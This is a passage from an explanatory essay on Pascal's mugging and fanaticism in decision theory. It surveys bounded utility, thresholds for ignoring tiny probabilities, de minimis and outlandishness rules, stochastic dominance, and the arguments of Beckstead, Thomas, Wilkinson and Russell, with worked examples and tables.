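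### Are such priors dogmatic?

A common complaint about all these low probabilities is that they are dogmatic. Beliefs should follow the evidence, and decisions should follow beliefs. Someone who lowers her credence in the mugger because she dislikes the result of the calculation is letting the decision she wants determine her belief. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal comes close to admitting this when he says he has no clear idea what his probability function should look like, except that it must keep the sum from diverging.

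Yudkowsky takes the complaint seriously because a penalty on a probability is a claim about the world. He looks for a reality that his combined penalty would describe correctly. The best he finds is a multiverse in which every program is a real world, longer programs have less reality, and each world's reality is divided among everything in it. He says he is confused about what this would mean.

A defender can reply that every prior is dogmatic in this sense. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. Someone who began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely must still give tails a 50 per cent chance on the next toss, because two sequences remain and they are equally likely. To learn anything from the first 99 tosses, she has to start with a preference for orderly sequences. She can't justify that preference by its past success, because that argument assumes the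 past is a guide to the future. People accept Occam's razor because they could learn nothing without something like it. If expected utilities don't converge without a penalty on vast stakes, an expected utility maximiser needs the penalty to decide anything, so the penalty seems to have a similar justification.

The comparison with a preference for simplicity is good but imperfect, because that preference still lets people discover complicated truths from amounts of evidence they can actually collect. No experience available to a human being could overturn a prior of 1 in 3^^^3, and no evidence at all could overturn a prior of zero. The penalty isn't strictly necessary either, since a bounded utility function also makes the sums converge, without changing beliefs.

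Hanson's penalty has the best defence against the charge of dogmatism, because it comes from counting how many people could have such power, and that count would be the same if nobody had ever thought of the mugging. Karnofsky, by contrast, writes that he has more confidence in his intuitions than in the framework, although he offers his prior as a summary of experience. He says that if the framework turned out to be flawed, he would probably keep objecting to these calculations until someone addressed his less formal misgivings.

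## Can the theory be changed so that it says no?

Pascal could also keep his credences and change the rule that turns them into a decision. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, his credence of one in 10 quadrillion does not seem foolish, and philosophers have proposed several ways to amend or replace the rule of multiplying it by the size of the prize.

### A ceiling on utility

A ceiling on utility lets someone who maximizes expected utility refuse the mugger, and for Bostrom's Pascal any ceiling below 10^16 utils is low enough. He gives the mugger a 10^-16 chance of keeping a promise, so under such a ceiling the expected utility of any promise would be less than the 1 util in Pascal's wallet.

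The ceiling need not change Pascal's everyday choices. Let the utility of x happy days be B × x/(x + B), where B, the ceiling, is 10^15 utils. One happy day is then worth almost exactly 1 util and a thousand days almost exactly 1,000, but the mugger's 10^18 days are worth slightly less than 10^15. The expected utility of the mugger's offer is about a tenth of a util, so Pascal keeps his money.

But how low the ceiling must be depends on Pascal's credence. If a more persuasive stranger raised his credence to one in a billion, a promise could be worth almost a million utils even under this ceiling. To be safe from every mugger he might believe with credence p, Pascal needs a ceiling below 1/p, and the lower he sets it, the sooner it affects choices that have nothing to do with muggers. He also needs a floor, or the mugger can switch to threats.

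The ceiling causes problems when outcomes come close to it. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that for some very large number n, saving n lives for certain is better than an almost certain chance of saving any larger number. If saving n lives already reaches 99.9 per cent of the ceiling, then a 99.8 per cent chance of saving a trillion times as many is worse.

She also describes a choice between two prospects, A and B, whose outcomes depend on a fair coin toss. In A, heads brings a huge number of happy lives and tails gives one person a headache. In B, heads brings far more happy lives and tails gives two people headaches. If both numbers of lives are close enough to the ceiling, the extra lives add less value than the second headache takes away, so A counts as better. Similarly, with a floor, one more lollipop can make up for an equally likely chance of vastly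 more people living miserable lives.

If utility measures how well the whole world goes, the amount a benefit adds also depends on how good the past was. Even a great benefit adds little if the past was so good that utility is already near its upper limit. Kosonen shows that an agent may therefore prefer a small chance of a modest benefit that comes only if humanity's past was mediocre, over a large chance of an enormous benefit that comes only if the past was great.

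Some of these worries are less serious than they look. One commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, Kaj Sotala's post on the rationality forum LessWrong, imagined two buttons. The teal one cures 1,000,001 people of terminal cancer. The cyan one cures 1,000,000 and gives whoever presses it a dollar. The commenter suggested that someone whose utility is near its ceiling would take the dollar. Another commenter answered that she should first add up everything she cares about on an unbounded scale and only then squeeze the total into a finite range. This keeps the outcomes in the same order, so she still presses the teal button.

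This is right as long as she knows what each button will do. A ceiling changes only how she compares gambles, and it has to change some of these comparisons or she would pay the mugger. But Kosonen's coin has even odds, so the ceiling also distorts how she compares gambles in which no outcome is improbable.

How much this matters depends on who stands to benefit. Pascal is buying happy days for himself, and he may find it hard to care whether he gets 10^15 or 10^18. Someone deciding how many people to save has less excuse for ignoring such a difference, since the last person saved has as much to lose as the first. Kosonen notes that bounded utilities are standard in decision theory but troubling in ethics.

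### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who raised the St Petersburg problem, also suggested an answer. In 1714 he wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea and named it Nicolausian discounting. He argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door".

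The simplest version of the rule is to choose a threshold, ignore every outcome whose probability falls below it, scale up the remaining probabilities so they sum to 1, and then maximise expected utility as usual. Monton suggests a threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks reasonable people may choose different ones. Pascal's credence in the mugger's promise is a fifth of that, so the prize is left out of the calculation and paying is a sure loss of 1 util.

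Pascal only narrowly avoids paying, because he gives a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger has magical powers at all, which is twice Monton's threshold. Had he been equally confident that the mugger would keep his promise, the prize would have stayed in the calculation and he would have paid. As Kosonen points out, a probability just above the threshold can still outweigh any sure good if the prize is large enough, and a chance of 1 in 2 quadrillion hardly seems a better reason to hand over a wallet than a slightly smaller chance. A vague threshold would make the change from ignoring the prize to counting it less abrupt, but the mugger could still succeed by raising Pascal's credence a little.

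### Where to put the threshold

Earlier thresholds were much higher. The French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a man of 56 would die within the day. He thought reasonable people ignored that risk. The mathematician Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768, the difference between the chances that a man of 47 and a man of 37 would die within 24 hours. He thought this difference would worry nobody. More recently, a forum post, *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, suggested one in a million because people routinely act to reduce or insure against risks of about that size.

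Any of these gives the St Petersburg game a finite price, roughly a dollar for each possible result whose probability is above the threshold.

| Threshold | Proposed by | Value of the St Petersburg game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon | about $13 |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet | about $17 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* | about $19 |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton | about $50 |

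In *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, MattAlexander (2025) asked readers where they would set a threshold and why, and listed nine possible answers with an objection to each. They range from having no threshold to "vibes", for which he half-seriously suggests 10 per cent, with an exception for normal precautions such as seat belts.

One of the nine, from Sotala, is to ignore any outcome that a person should expect to happen less than once in a lifetime of similar deals. People often justify expected utility by the long run, because someone who takes many similar bets will probably end up with about the average result. Sotala imagines a person who accepts one deal every second for 60 years, each with a 10^-21 chance of paying off. After 1.9 billion deals, she has almost certainly won nothing. But most people should expect less than one serious car crash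 or house fire in their lives, so if they followed this rule they wouldn't bother with seat belts or fire insurance. Sotala concedes that his cut-off is probably too high and says he doesn't know how to choose a better one.

A commenter under the 2025 post recommended the Kelly criterion, a rule for gamblers who bet repeatedly and want their wealth to grow as fast as possible. If a bet wins k times the stake with probability p, and otherwise loses the stake, the gambler should bet the fraction p − (1 − p)/k of her wealth. That fraction never exceeds p, however large k is, so Pascal should risk at most one ten-quadrillionth of his fortune.

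But the criterion maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm has no lower limit. As another commenter showed, someone who follows the criterion would give up 90 per cent of her wealth to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing all but a googolplexth of it. The logarithm has no upper limit either, so if the mugger will accept only the whole wallet and promises a googolplex livres, she will pay, provided she has some money left at home.

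### Small risks that add up

A threshold on probability also makes decisions depend on how people describe the possibilities. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, gives the example of someone who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses in the area has asbestos in its walls. Half of these houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, and both kinds are equally harmful. Suppose he ignores any outcome with a probability below 1 in 15,000. If he lists "asbestos dust" as one outcome, its probability is above the threshold and he has to consider it. If he lists blue dust and brown dust separately, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so he ignores both and can drill.

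The most detailed description is no better. If he distinguishes outcomes by the exact quantity of plaster, wood and concrete dust that comes out, every outcome has a probability below the threshold, and he has none left to calculate an expected utility from.

A defender can group outcomes by their utility, so that blue and brown dust count as one outcome because they are equally bad. This fails if one is slightly worse than the other. Kosonen discusses a better version, tail discounting, which orders outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small amount of probability at each end. The two kinds of dust are then next to each other at the bad end, and their combined probability is too large to ignore. Pascal's 10^18 happy days are alone at the good end, so he can still ignore them.

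Risks also add up over time. According to Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 that people who ignore small probabilities will accept arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily little reward. This can happen through repetition. Suppose someone uses Buffon's threshold and can press a button that pays one cent but has a 1-in-20,000 chance of killing her. She ignores the risk and presses it. If she reasons the same way each time, 20,000 presses would earn her $200, but she has a 63 per cent chance of being killed in the process.

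The natural reply is that she should judge the whole series of presses together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, another forum post, makes this suggestion about seat belts. The chance of dying on one drive is tiny, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so a person can treat wearing a seat belt on each drive as part of a policy against the larger risk.

This is sensible advice, but it weakens the defence against muggers. Suppose Pascal expects to meet six such muggers in his life and thinks each has an independent 10^-16 chance of being honest. The chance that at least one is honest is about 6 × 10^-16, which is above Monton's threshold, so if Pascal judges policies, he should adopt a policy of paying.

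Policies are also harder to define when the risk is spread over many people. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems that would probably stop it together, though each has only a tiny chance of doing so alone. If every operator ignores her own tiny chance, the asteroid hits Earth. To avoid this, each operator has to consider what they could all achieve together. But then an operator must act if strangers elsewhere have similar systems, though she may ignore the same tiny chance if hers is the only one.

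### Paying to keep a ticket

Kosonen thinks money pumps may be the most challenging problem for every version of the rule, including tail discounting. The problem arises because a probability can start below the threshold and rise above it as someone learns more. She illustrates this with two lottery tickets while discussing a related view, on which people ignore whatever they know will not happen. The example also applies to someone who ignores small probabilities.

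Suppose a woman cares only about expected winnings and ignores chances below a threshold of one in a million. Ticket A pays $1 billion for guessing all seven numbers, which has a 1-in-10-million chance. Ticket B pays $100,000 for guessing at least five, which has a 1-in-10,000 chance. She values B at about $10 and A at nothing.

She holds ticket B. She knows that if she gets at least five numbers right, someone will offer to swap it for A. By then, her chance of having all seven right will be 1 in 1,000, which she doesn't ignore, so she will accept. But A still looks worthless to her now, so she pays $5 to cancel the offer and stop herself from swapping. She now has ticket B and $5 less, although she could have kept B for free by refusing to swap.

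She could avoid the loss by resolving now to refuse the swap later, and sticking to it. But if the moment comes, she will have to turn down a ticket she then values at $1 million to keep one worth $100,000. Her defenders can at least point out that fanatics can be money-pumped too, since Kosonen describes a money pump for them built from St Petersburg games.

Fixing one problem with the rule of ignoring improbable outcomes tends to create another. In *A Dilemma for Nicolausian Discounting*, Cibinel (2023) considers lotteries in which every outcome is improbable. Since nobody should ignore all the outcomes, the rule needs a procedure for deciding which to keep. He argues that any precise procedure leads either to fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the context does not help.

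### Ignoring the far-fetched

Perhaps whether people may ignore a possibility depends on how abnormal it is, rather than how improbable. A particular run of 60 coin tosses is less likely than one in a quintillion, yet nobody thinks it far-fetched. On Smith's account, people may ignore a possibility when it is sufficiently abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation if it happened. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes longer, there must be an explanation, such as a breakdown or a traffic jam. If a poker player with three of a kind loses to a better hand, she has been unlucky, but her loss needs no special explanation. Smith calls a risk small enough to ignore *de minimis*, after the legal principle that the law ignores trifles.

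He supports this by comparing two ways to get pills for a friend's headache. Driving to the pharmacy carries a small risk of killing someone on the way. The other way is to enter an innocent person in a lottery in which she dies if the one marked ticket comes up. With enough tickets, a death is less likely in the lottery than on the drive, yet many people would make the drive and refuse the lottery. A death on the road would need an explanation, such as failed brakes, whereas the marked ticket could come up as easily as any other.

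Smith turns this into a rule by giving each outcome a degree of abnormality, starting at 0 for the most normal outcomes and rising to 1, 2 and so on. The decision-maker drops every outcome above a chosen degree and calculates expected utility from the rest with ordinary probabilities. The degree of "X or Y" is the lower of the two degrees, because explaining either one is enough. This largely removes the asbestos problem, since if a risk counts, at least one of the parts it is divided into must count too.

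Smith's own mugger is a stranger who claims he can order a nuclear strike and will do so unless he gets the wallet. If the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a billion and the strike would kill several billion people, the expected number of deaths from refusing is several. Under Smith's rule, one may ignore the threat because the stranger's claim, if true, would need a great deal of explaining. The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's Operator of the Seventh Dimension, so Pascal may keep his wallet whatever his credence and however large the prize. Smith does not commit himself to the stronger claim that Pascal must keep it.

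He raises a serious problem for the rule himself. After an earthquake, 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, which will collapse if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested each support carefully, so a failure would be abnormal. Because abnormality does not add up the way probability does, the collapse of the roof is no less abnormal than the failure of a single support, and the rule might allow someone thinking of moving in to ignore it. But if each support has a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, the roof has an 18 per cent chance of collapsing.

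A stricter threshold would make the would-be tenant consider the collapse, though Smith admits that this looks ad hoc unless something else justifies it. In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (2026), Smith argues that reinterpreting his theory can partly avoid the criticism that risks add up. Another difficulty is that an outcome can be less normal because it is more extreme. A very high level of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in buildings, is both less normal and more dangerous than a moderate one, so the rule could let a householder ignore the worst case while making her consider a milder one. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* responds to objections from Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson and outlines some ways to modify the theory.

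Kaczmarek reaches a similar idea by comparing two cases. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for Kaczmarek's pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In exchange for the same pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. He would refuse the man and accept the warlord's offer, and he suspects many people would do the same. A threshold on probability can't explain this difference if the two chances are about equally small.

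The difference, he thinks, is that snow in Los Angeles fits his understanding of the world, while the spell would force him to abandon it. His first attempt at a rule was that people may ignore any possibility far enough from their best model of reality, but he found that it goes wrong when they are unsure which model is right:

- Suppose you have built a device in your garage. If string theory is true, it will destroy the world, and if a rival theory is true, it will do nothing. You think each theory is 50 per cent likely. Destruction is at a distance of 1 from reality on string theory and 100 on the rival, so its average distance is 50.5. That is already quite far-fetched, and the rule might let you ignore the danger and switch the device on.
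- Suppose there are three possible events. You give 49 per cent credence to a model that favours the first, 49 per cent to a model that favours the third and 2 per cent to a model that favours the second. The second event lies between the others on both leading models, so its average distance is about 98, against about 102 for each of the others. With a cut-off of 100, you may ignore the other two and treat the second as certain.

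Kaczmarek therefore brings probability back. In his final version, an event is outlandish if it happens only in models that a person barely believes and that together get a tiny share of her credence. People may ignore outlandish outcomes, such as the mugger's spell. Snow is not outlandish. Neither is the danger from the garage device, because a theory with 50 per cent credence supports it.

Kaczmarek's revised rule still has a problem because it says only that people "may" ignore outlandish outcomes. If two outlandish bets are equally unlikely and one pays twice as much, a person could ignore the better bet and take the worse one. Kaczmarek could avoid this by requiring people to ignore all outlandish outcomes, but he is inclined to let them take a chance on magic if they want to. Someone must also decide how small a "tiny" share of credence is, so the rule brings back a probability threshold,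 though it now applies to whole pictures of the world instead of single events.

Kaczmarek does not claim that his rule prevents every swindle. The warlord may be lying about the medicine, and such a lie would not be outlandish. But a mugger can promise only so much within ordinary physics. To promise more, he has to invoke magic, which the rule lets people ignore. Kaczmarek suspects that his rule and Smith's give different answers in Moonshot. If snow at dawn in Los Angeles would need a special explanation, Smith's rule might let a person ignore the chance of saving the children.

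### Stochastic dominance

Another approach is to give up the sum altogether. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach at least one. For example, a ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads dominates a ticket that pays $5 if it lands tails, even though the second ticket does better on tails. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) explores the view that rationality requires only that people avoid dominated options.

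By itself, this principle lets Pascal either pay or keep his wallet. Keeping it gives him a better chance of ending up with at least 1 util, and paying gives him a better chance of at least a million, so neither option dominates. But the principle seems far too weak, because it would also let him turn down a 99 per cent chance of a million livres in favour of one livre for certain.

Tarsney answers that the outcome people care about rarely depends on their choice alone. Someone picking a fund for her pension cares about her total wealth at 65, most of which may come from elsewhere. Likewise, someone who cares about the total amount of good in the world is very unsure how much there will be, whatever she does. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty, and it can make one option dominate another that it otherwise would not.

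Saving one life for certain makes the world slightly more likely to reach any given level of total value, because the background might have left it one life short. A gamble that might save many lives also makes this more likely, because if it succeeds, it can raise the world to that level from much further below. If the background is uncertain enough, the gamble may increase the probability more at every level, and then it dominates saving one life for certain.

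Suppose the background follows a Laplace distribution, which has a peak in the middle and tails that shrink exponentially on both sides, with a spread of b. A gamble with a probability p of gaining V, and otherwise nothing, then dominates a certain gain of v when V is large enough to satisfy

p × (1 − e^(−V/b)) > 1 − e^(−v/b).

If b is much larger than both prizes, this inequality is almost the same as pV > v, the test for higher expected value. But the left side of the original inequality can never exceed p, so if p is below about v/b, no prize is large enough. The table gives the results when the safe option saves one life and b is 1,000 lives.

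| Chance of success | Lives at which expected values are equal | Lives above which the gamble dominates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | about 10.05 |
| 1% | 100 | about 105 |
| 0.2% | 500 | about 693 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 7,600 |
| 0.05% | 2,000 | no number is enough |

In ordinary cases, then, a person who avoids dominated options has to choose much as an expected value maximiser would. But when the chance of success is small enough, she may decline the gamble however large the payoff. The cut-off depends on how uncertain she is and how much the safe option is worth, so no one has to choose it. MattAlexander reports that Tarsney has suggested a cut-off of about 1 in 1 billion for practical purposes.

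For Bostrom's Pascal, v is 1 util and p is 10^-16, so in this model paying can dominate only if his background uncertainty has a spread of at least 10^16 happy days. If he cares only about his own life, he is unsure of perhaps tens of thousands of days, and he may keep his wallet. But if he counts everyone's happy days, his uncertainty may be large enough that a big enough promise would oblige him to pay. Eight billion people live through about 3 × 10^12 days a year, so someone who is unsure whether humanity will last another century or another hundred thousand years is unsure of far more than 10^16 days. The mugger can also improve his chances by asking for less, because the cut-off is lower when Pascal has less to give up.

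Kosonen points out that stochastic dominance sometimes requires fanatical choices, because for any small probability, some possible state of background uncertainty makes the long shot dominate. Tarsney can reply that this depends on what a person's uncertainty is like. If it followed a normal curve, whose tails shrink very quickly, a gamble that might gain nothing could never dominate a sure gain. But few people could confidently say what shape the tails of their uncertainty about the whole world have, and whether Pascal has to pay may depend on that shape.

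It also seems odd that the number of happy people on a distant planet, whom Pascal can't affect, should matter to whether he gives his wallet to a stranger. Tarsney defends this consequence, but the argument doesn't apply to people who care about the difference they make and not about how well the world goes overall. They have no background to add, so the principle again permits them to do almost anything, including refusing both the mugger and the 99 per cent chance of a million livres.

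## What does refusing cost, and why do some philosophers accept fanaticism?

Even a cleverer repair would have some problem of this kind. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that anyone who ranks gambles must accept fanaticism, refuse some trades that look like clear improvements, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

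Their paper opens with a story in which God gives a dying man a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works only with probability 0.999, and the man accepts. The devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps offering swaps that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he dies that night.

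### Which trade should Pascal refuse?

Bostrom's Pascal can get into the same trouble in fewer steps. Suppose he is certain to get one happy day, which he values as much as his wallet. A trader offers to swap it for a 99 per cent chance of ten happy days and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Each later trade multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of winning by 0.99.

| Trades made | Happy days promised | Chance of getting them |
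|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | about 98% |
| 69 | 10^69 | about 50% |
| 459 | 10^459 | about 1% |
| 1,375 | 10^1,375 | about 1 in a million |
| 3,666 | 10^3,666 | just under 1 in 10^16 |

By the end, Pascal has given up a guaranteed happy day for a prize he has almost no chance of getting, about the same chance he gave Bostrom's mugger of keeping his promise. The trader can make each offer more attractive by multiplying the prize by a googol instead of ten. He can also cut the chance by 0.001 per cent instead of 1 per cent each time and reach the same point in about 3.7 million trades. To avoid this result, Pascal has to refuse at least one of the trades.

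There are three positions Pascal can take:

- Fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness: no chance is too small if the prize is large enough.
- Timidity: at some point, a slightly lower chance of a larger prize is no improvement, however much larger the prize is. This remains true however strictly one defines "slightly".
- Non-transitivity: some option A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

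A short proof shows that Pascal must accept at least one of timidity, fanaticism and intransitivity. If he is not timid, a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight drop in its probability. The trader can then start from any sure good and build a chain of tickets, each of which Pascal ranks above the one before, until the chance of winning is as small as the trader likes. If Pascal's ranking is transitive, he ranks the last ticket above the sure good, which makes him a fanatic. The proof does not use utilities or require him to multiply them by probabilities.

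The repairs from the last section make Pascal stop at very different points. With the utility function capped at 10^15 utils, he makes 17 trades. He then has an 84 per cent chance of 10^17 happy days, and he would not swap it for an 83 per cent chance of any number of days, however large. If he instead ignores probabilities below Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, he makes 3,505 trades. By then he has exchanged a certain happy day for a ticket that is almost sure to be worthless, and he refuses the next trade even though it is on the same terms as all those he accepted.

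If Pascal's preferences are non-transitive, he might accept every trade and then pay to get his guaranteed day back, and the trader could start again. Beckstead and Thomas do not favour rejecting transitivity, but they think a reader could reasonably become more confident in doing so after seeing the problems with the other two options.

### What timidity costs

Stopping after 17 trades may not seem so bad when the prize is more happy days for oneself, but Beckstead and Thomas make timidity look worse with a raffle. The golden ticket has a 10 per cent chance of coming up, and if it does, a machine will save 1,000 lives. A proposed new machine would save 10,000, but 1 per cent of the time it would fail and save 999. The new raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people and a 0.1 per cent chance of saving 999, which seems much better. Another redesign would save 100,000 if the machine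 works and 998 if it fails.

After 1,000 redesigns, the machine saves 10^1,003 people if it works and nobody if it fails. Each redesign multiplied the lives saved in one outcome by ten and saved one fewer person in another outcome that was 99 times less likely. Someone who is timid about this case will say that the final machine is no better than the original, because the chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10 to 9.9 per cent. If her ranking is transitive, she must also say that at least one of the redesigns was not an improvement.

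Timidity about threats is even harder to defend. We can just about believe that extra years of happiness eventually stop mattering much to the person who enjoys them, but Beckstead and Thomas doubt that extra years of misery become any less bad. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill people, so anyone who refuses him because her utilities have a lower bound has to say that, beyond some number, additional deaths make the outcome almost no worse.

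### Dyson's Wager

Wilkinson thinks these consequences of rejecting fanaticism are bad enough that we should accept it. His main example is Dyson's Wager, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor has $2,000 and must choose between two charities. One distributes bednets and is certain to prevent one death from malaria. The other studies how to build computers out of positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, such computers could run blissful minds forever. The chance that this donation makes the difference might be 1 in 10^100.

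Fanaticism is about finite prizes, but it extends to the wager, which offers infinitely many lives. If a tiny chance of creating some finite number of blissful lives is better than saving one person, the same chance of creating infinitely many is better still.

Wilkinson admits that his own intuition is against the speculative charity. Most people who have defended it did so because expected value theory requires it, and he wants arguments that would persuade someone who rejects that theory. He begins with a continuum argument, a chain like the devil's. Besides transitivity, it needs a premise he calls Minimal Trade-Offs: for some fixed proportion, perhaps 99.9999 per cent, cutting the probability of any prize to that proportion of what it was can always be offset by a large enough increase in the prize. He concedes that a reader may find it easier to give up this premise than to accept fanaticism.

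Wilkinson's next argument uses Scale Independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, multiplying every prize in both by the same number doesn't change that. He assumes that the value of the world is the total value of all the lives in it, so the thousandth life saved counts as much as the first.

Suppose someone thinks that no prize at odds of ε, however large, is better than saving 1,000 people for certain. If she also thinks that some prize at those odds is better than saving one person for certain, she contradicts herself. Scale Independence lets us multiply both sides by 1,000, so a larger prize at the same odds must be better than saving 1,000 people. She could reply that no prize at odds of ε is better than even a trivial benefit for certain. But then, somewhere between ε and certainty, there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, where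 no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

A ceiling on utility causes the first problem. With Pascal's ceiling of 10^15 utils, a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 happy days is better than one happy day for certain, but multiplying both numbers of days by 10^15 makes the certain option about 50 times better. A threshold on probability causes the second problem, at the threshold itself.

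### Lives on a distant planet

Wilkinson also argues, as do Beckstead and Thomas, that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on events they cannot affect. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a simple version of this argument involving Kepler-186f, a planet about 500 light years away. It can be worked through with small numbers.

A safe option on Earth creates one happy life for certain, and a risky one has a 10 per cent chance of creating 11. Nothing we do affects Kepler-186f, but we are unsure how many happy lives it contains. Suppose it has none if the risky option would succeed. Otherwise it has between one and ten, with an overall chance of 9 per cent for each number. The table gives the chance of each total across both places.

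| Total happy lives | With the safe option | With the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The only difference is that the risky option moves a 1 per cent chance from the lowest total to the highest, so it stochastically dominates the safe option. Under a principle called Simple Separability, for gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, adding the same uncertain distant lives to two options never changes which is better. So the risky option must also be better if we leave Kepler-186f out.

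The same method works for any probability if we give the distant planet more possible populations. If the risky option's chance of success is 10^-16, a prize of 10^16 + 1 lives is enough. Anyone who says that no prize at those odds is worth more than saving one life for certain must therefore reject stochastic dominance or let the lives on Kepler-186f affect what she should do on Earth.

### Egypt and the Indus Valley

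In that example, the number of lives on the distant planet depends on whether the gamble on Earth would succeed. Wilkinson's own arguments use uncertainty about the past that is unrelated to the gamble. They are based on an old objection to the view that we should maximise the average happiness of everyone who ever lives. On that view, whether to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, so prospective parents might need to study Egyptology.

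Wilkinson's principle of Background Independence rules out a ceiling on the total value of the world. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another, it remains so when we add the same known amount of value to every outcome of both. A ceiling violates this because it makes the worth of a new benefit depend on how good the past was.

Other opponents of fanaticism can accept Background Independence, but Wilkinson argues that they face a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a donor thinks that a chance ε of saving any number of lives is no better than saving one life for certain. As Tarsney found, enough uncertainty about the rest of the world can make a long shot stochastically dominate a safe option. Wilkinson's example represents this uncertainty with a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails, whose spread must be at least 1/ε lives. If the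 donor is that uncertain about ancient Egypt, she must prefer the long shot. Her choice then depends on her beliefs about Egypt, even though neither donation can change what happened there.

With ε at 10^-16, the donor would have to be unsure about Egypt by 10^16 lives, and nobody is that unsure. Wilkinson accepts that knowing some history may reduce the problem, but he finds it absurd that beliefs about Egypt should matter at all. His argument also works with distant galaxies, where uncertainty on that scale is more believable.

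He thinks a further problem, the Indology objection, is worse. Archaeologists know less about the Indus Valley civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE, than about ancient Egypt. Suppose the donor is uncertain about the Indus Valley in the way just described, so she prefers the long shot. She could spend years studying the civilisation and learn exactly how much value it contained. Background Independence implies that, whatever she learned, she would then judge the long shot no better than the safe option. She knows this before she starts, yet she must keep preferring the long shot until she has done the research.

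Wilkinson calls this "deeply irrational". His complaint relies on a premise that Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, names Negative Reflection. Under this principle, if A would not be better than B whatever the answer to some question, then A is not better than B now.

### Games that break the premises

Russell isn't persuaded by either the argument from distant places or the one from the Indus Valley, because the principles behind them lead to contradictions. He draws on the philosopher Zach Goodsell, who applied an earlier result about St Petersburg games to population ethics. Kosonen uses two coins to explain the contradiction.

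Someone tosses a dime until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, Earth and the planet Kepler-186f each get 2^n happy lives. A second pair of games adds one toss of a penny. If the penny lands heads, Earth gets one life and Kepler-186f gets 2^(n+1) − 1. If it lands tails, the planets swap outcomes. Each planet then has a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven and so on, which is one life fewer at each stage than in the original game. By stochastic dominance, the original game is therefore better on each planet. If what happens on one planet is irrelevant to what is better on the other, the original pair must also be better overall.

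But the two pairs always produce the same total. If the dime first lands heads on its second toss, for example, the original games give four lives to each planet, and the new ones give one life to one planet and seven to the other, so both pairs produce eight. So if only the number of lives matters, neither pair can be better than the other, and stochastic dominance is inconsistent with full Separability, which extends Simple Separability to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes.

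Simple Separability avoids this problem because it does not apply to endless games, and the argument about Kepler-186f relied only on Simple Separability. Russell asks why anyone should believe it once the general principle has failed, since the natural reason to believe either is that distant events are irrelevant. If distant events are sometimes relevant, we should be less confident that they are irrelevant in finite cases. But the mugger's offer has only two possible outcomes, and Kosonen notes that philosophers still dispute how much we can learn about finite cases from infinite ones.

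Russell's objection to the Indology argument is more damaging. If fanaticism is true, some endless games are better than any prize they could award. Suppose two such games use separate coins, and the second awards one more life than the first at every stage. Stochastic dominance implies that the second game is better. But whatever the second game awards, we will learn that it is a finite number of lives, which is worse than a chance to play the first game. Negative Reflection then implies that the second game was never better. A fanatic must therefore reject stochastic dominance or Negative Reflection, and the Indology argument relies on both.

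Russell also shows that weaker principles can restore an argument for fanaticism about either goods or harms. One is a version of the Sure Thing Principle: if two options are equally good supposing some event doesn't happen, the one that is better supposing it does happen is better overall. He is undecided, because the general principles count against fanaticism while restricted versions support it.

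According to Kosonen, Wilkinson replied in 2024 by defending Separability only where the distant uncertainty is probabilistically independent of the options. The dime and penny games are correlated, so they are not counterexamples to this restricted principle, which still leads to fanaticism when combined with stochastic dominance. One reason to accept the restricted principle is that it keeps as much of Separability as consistency allows. That is a respectable reason, but weaker than the original thought that distant lives are irrelevant.

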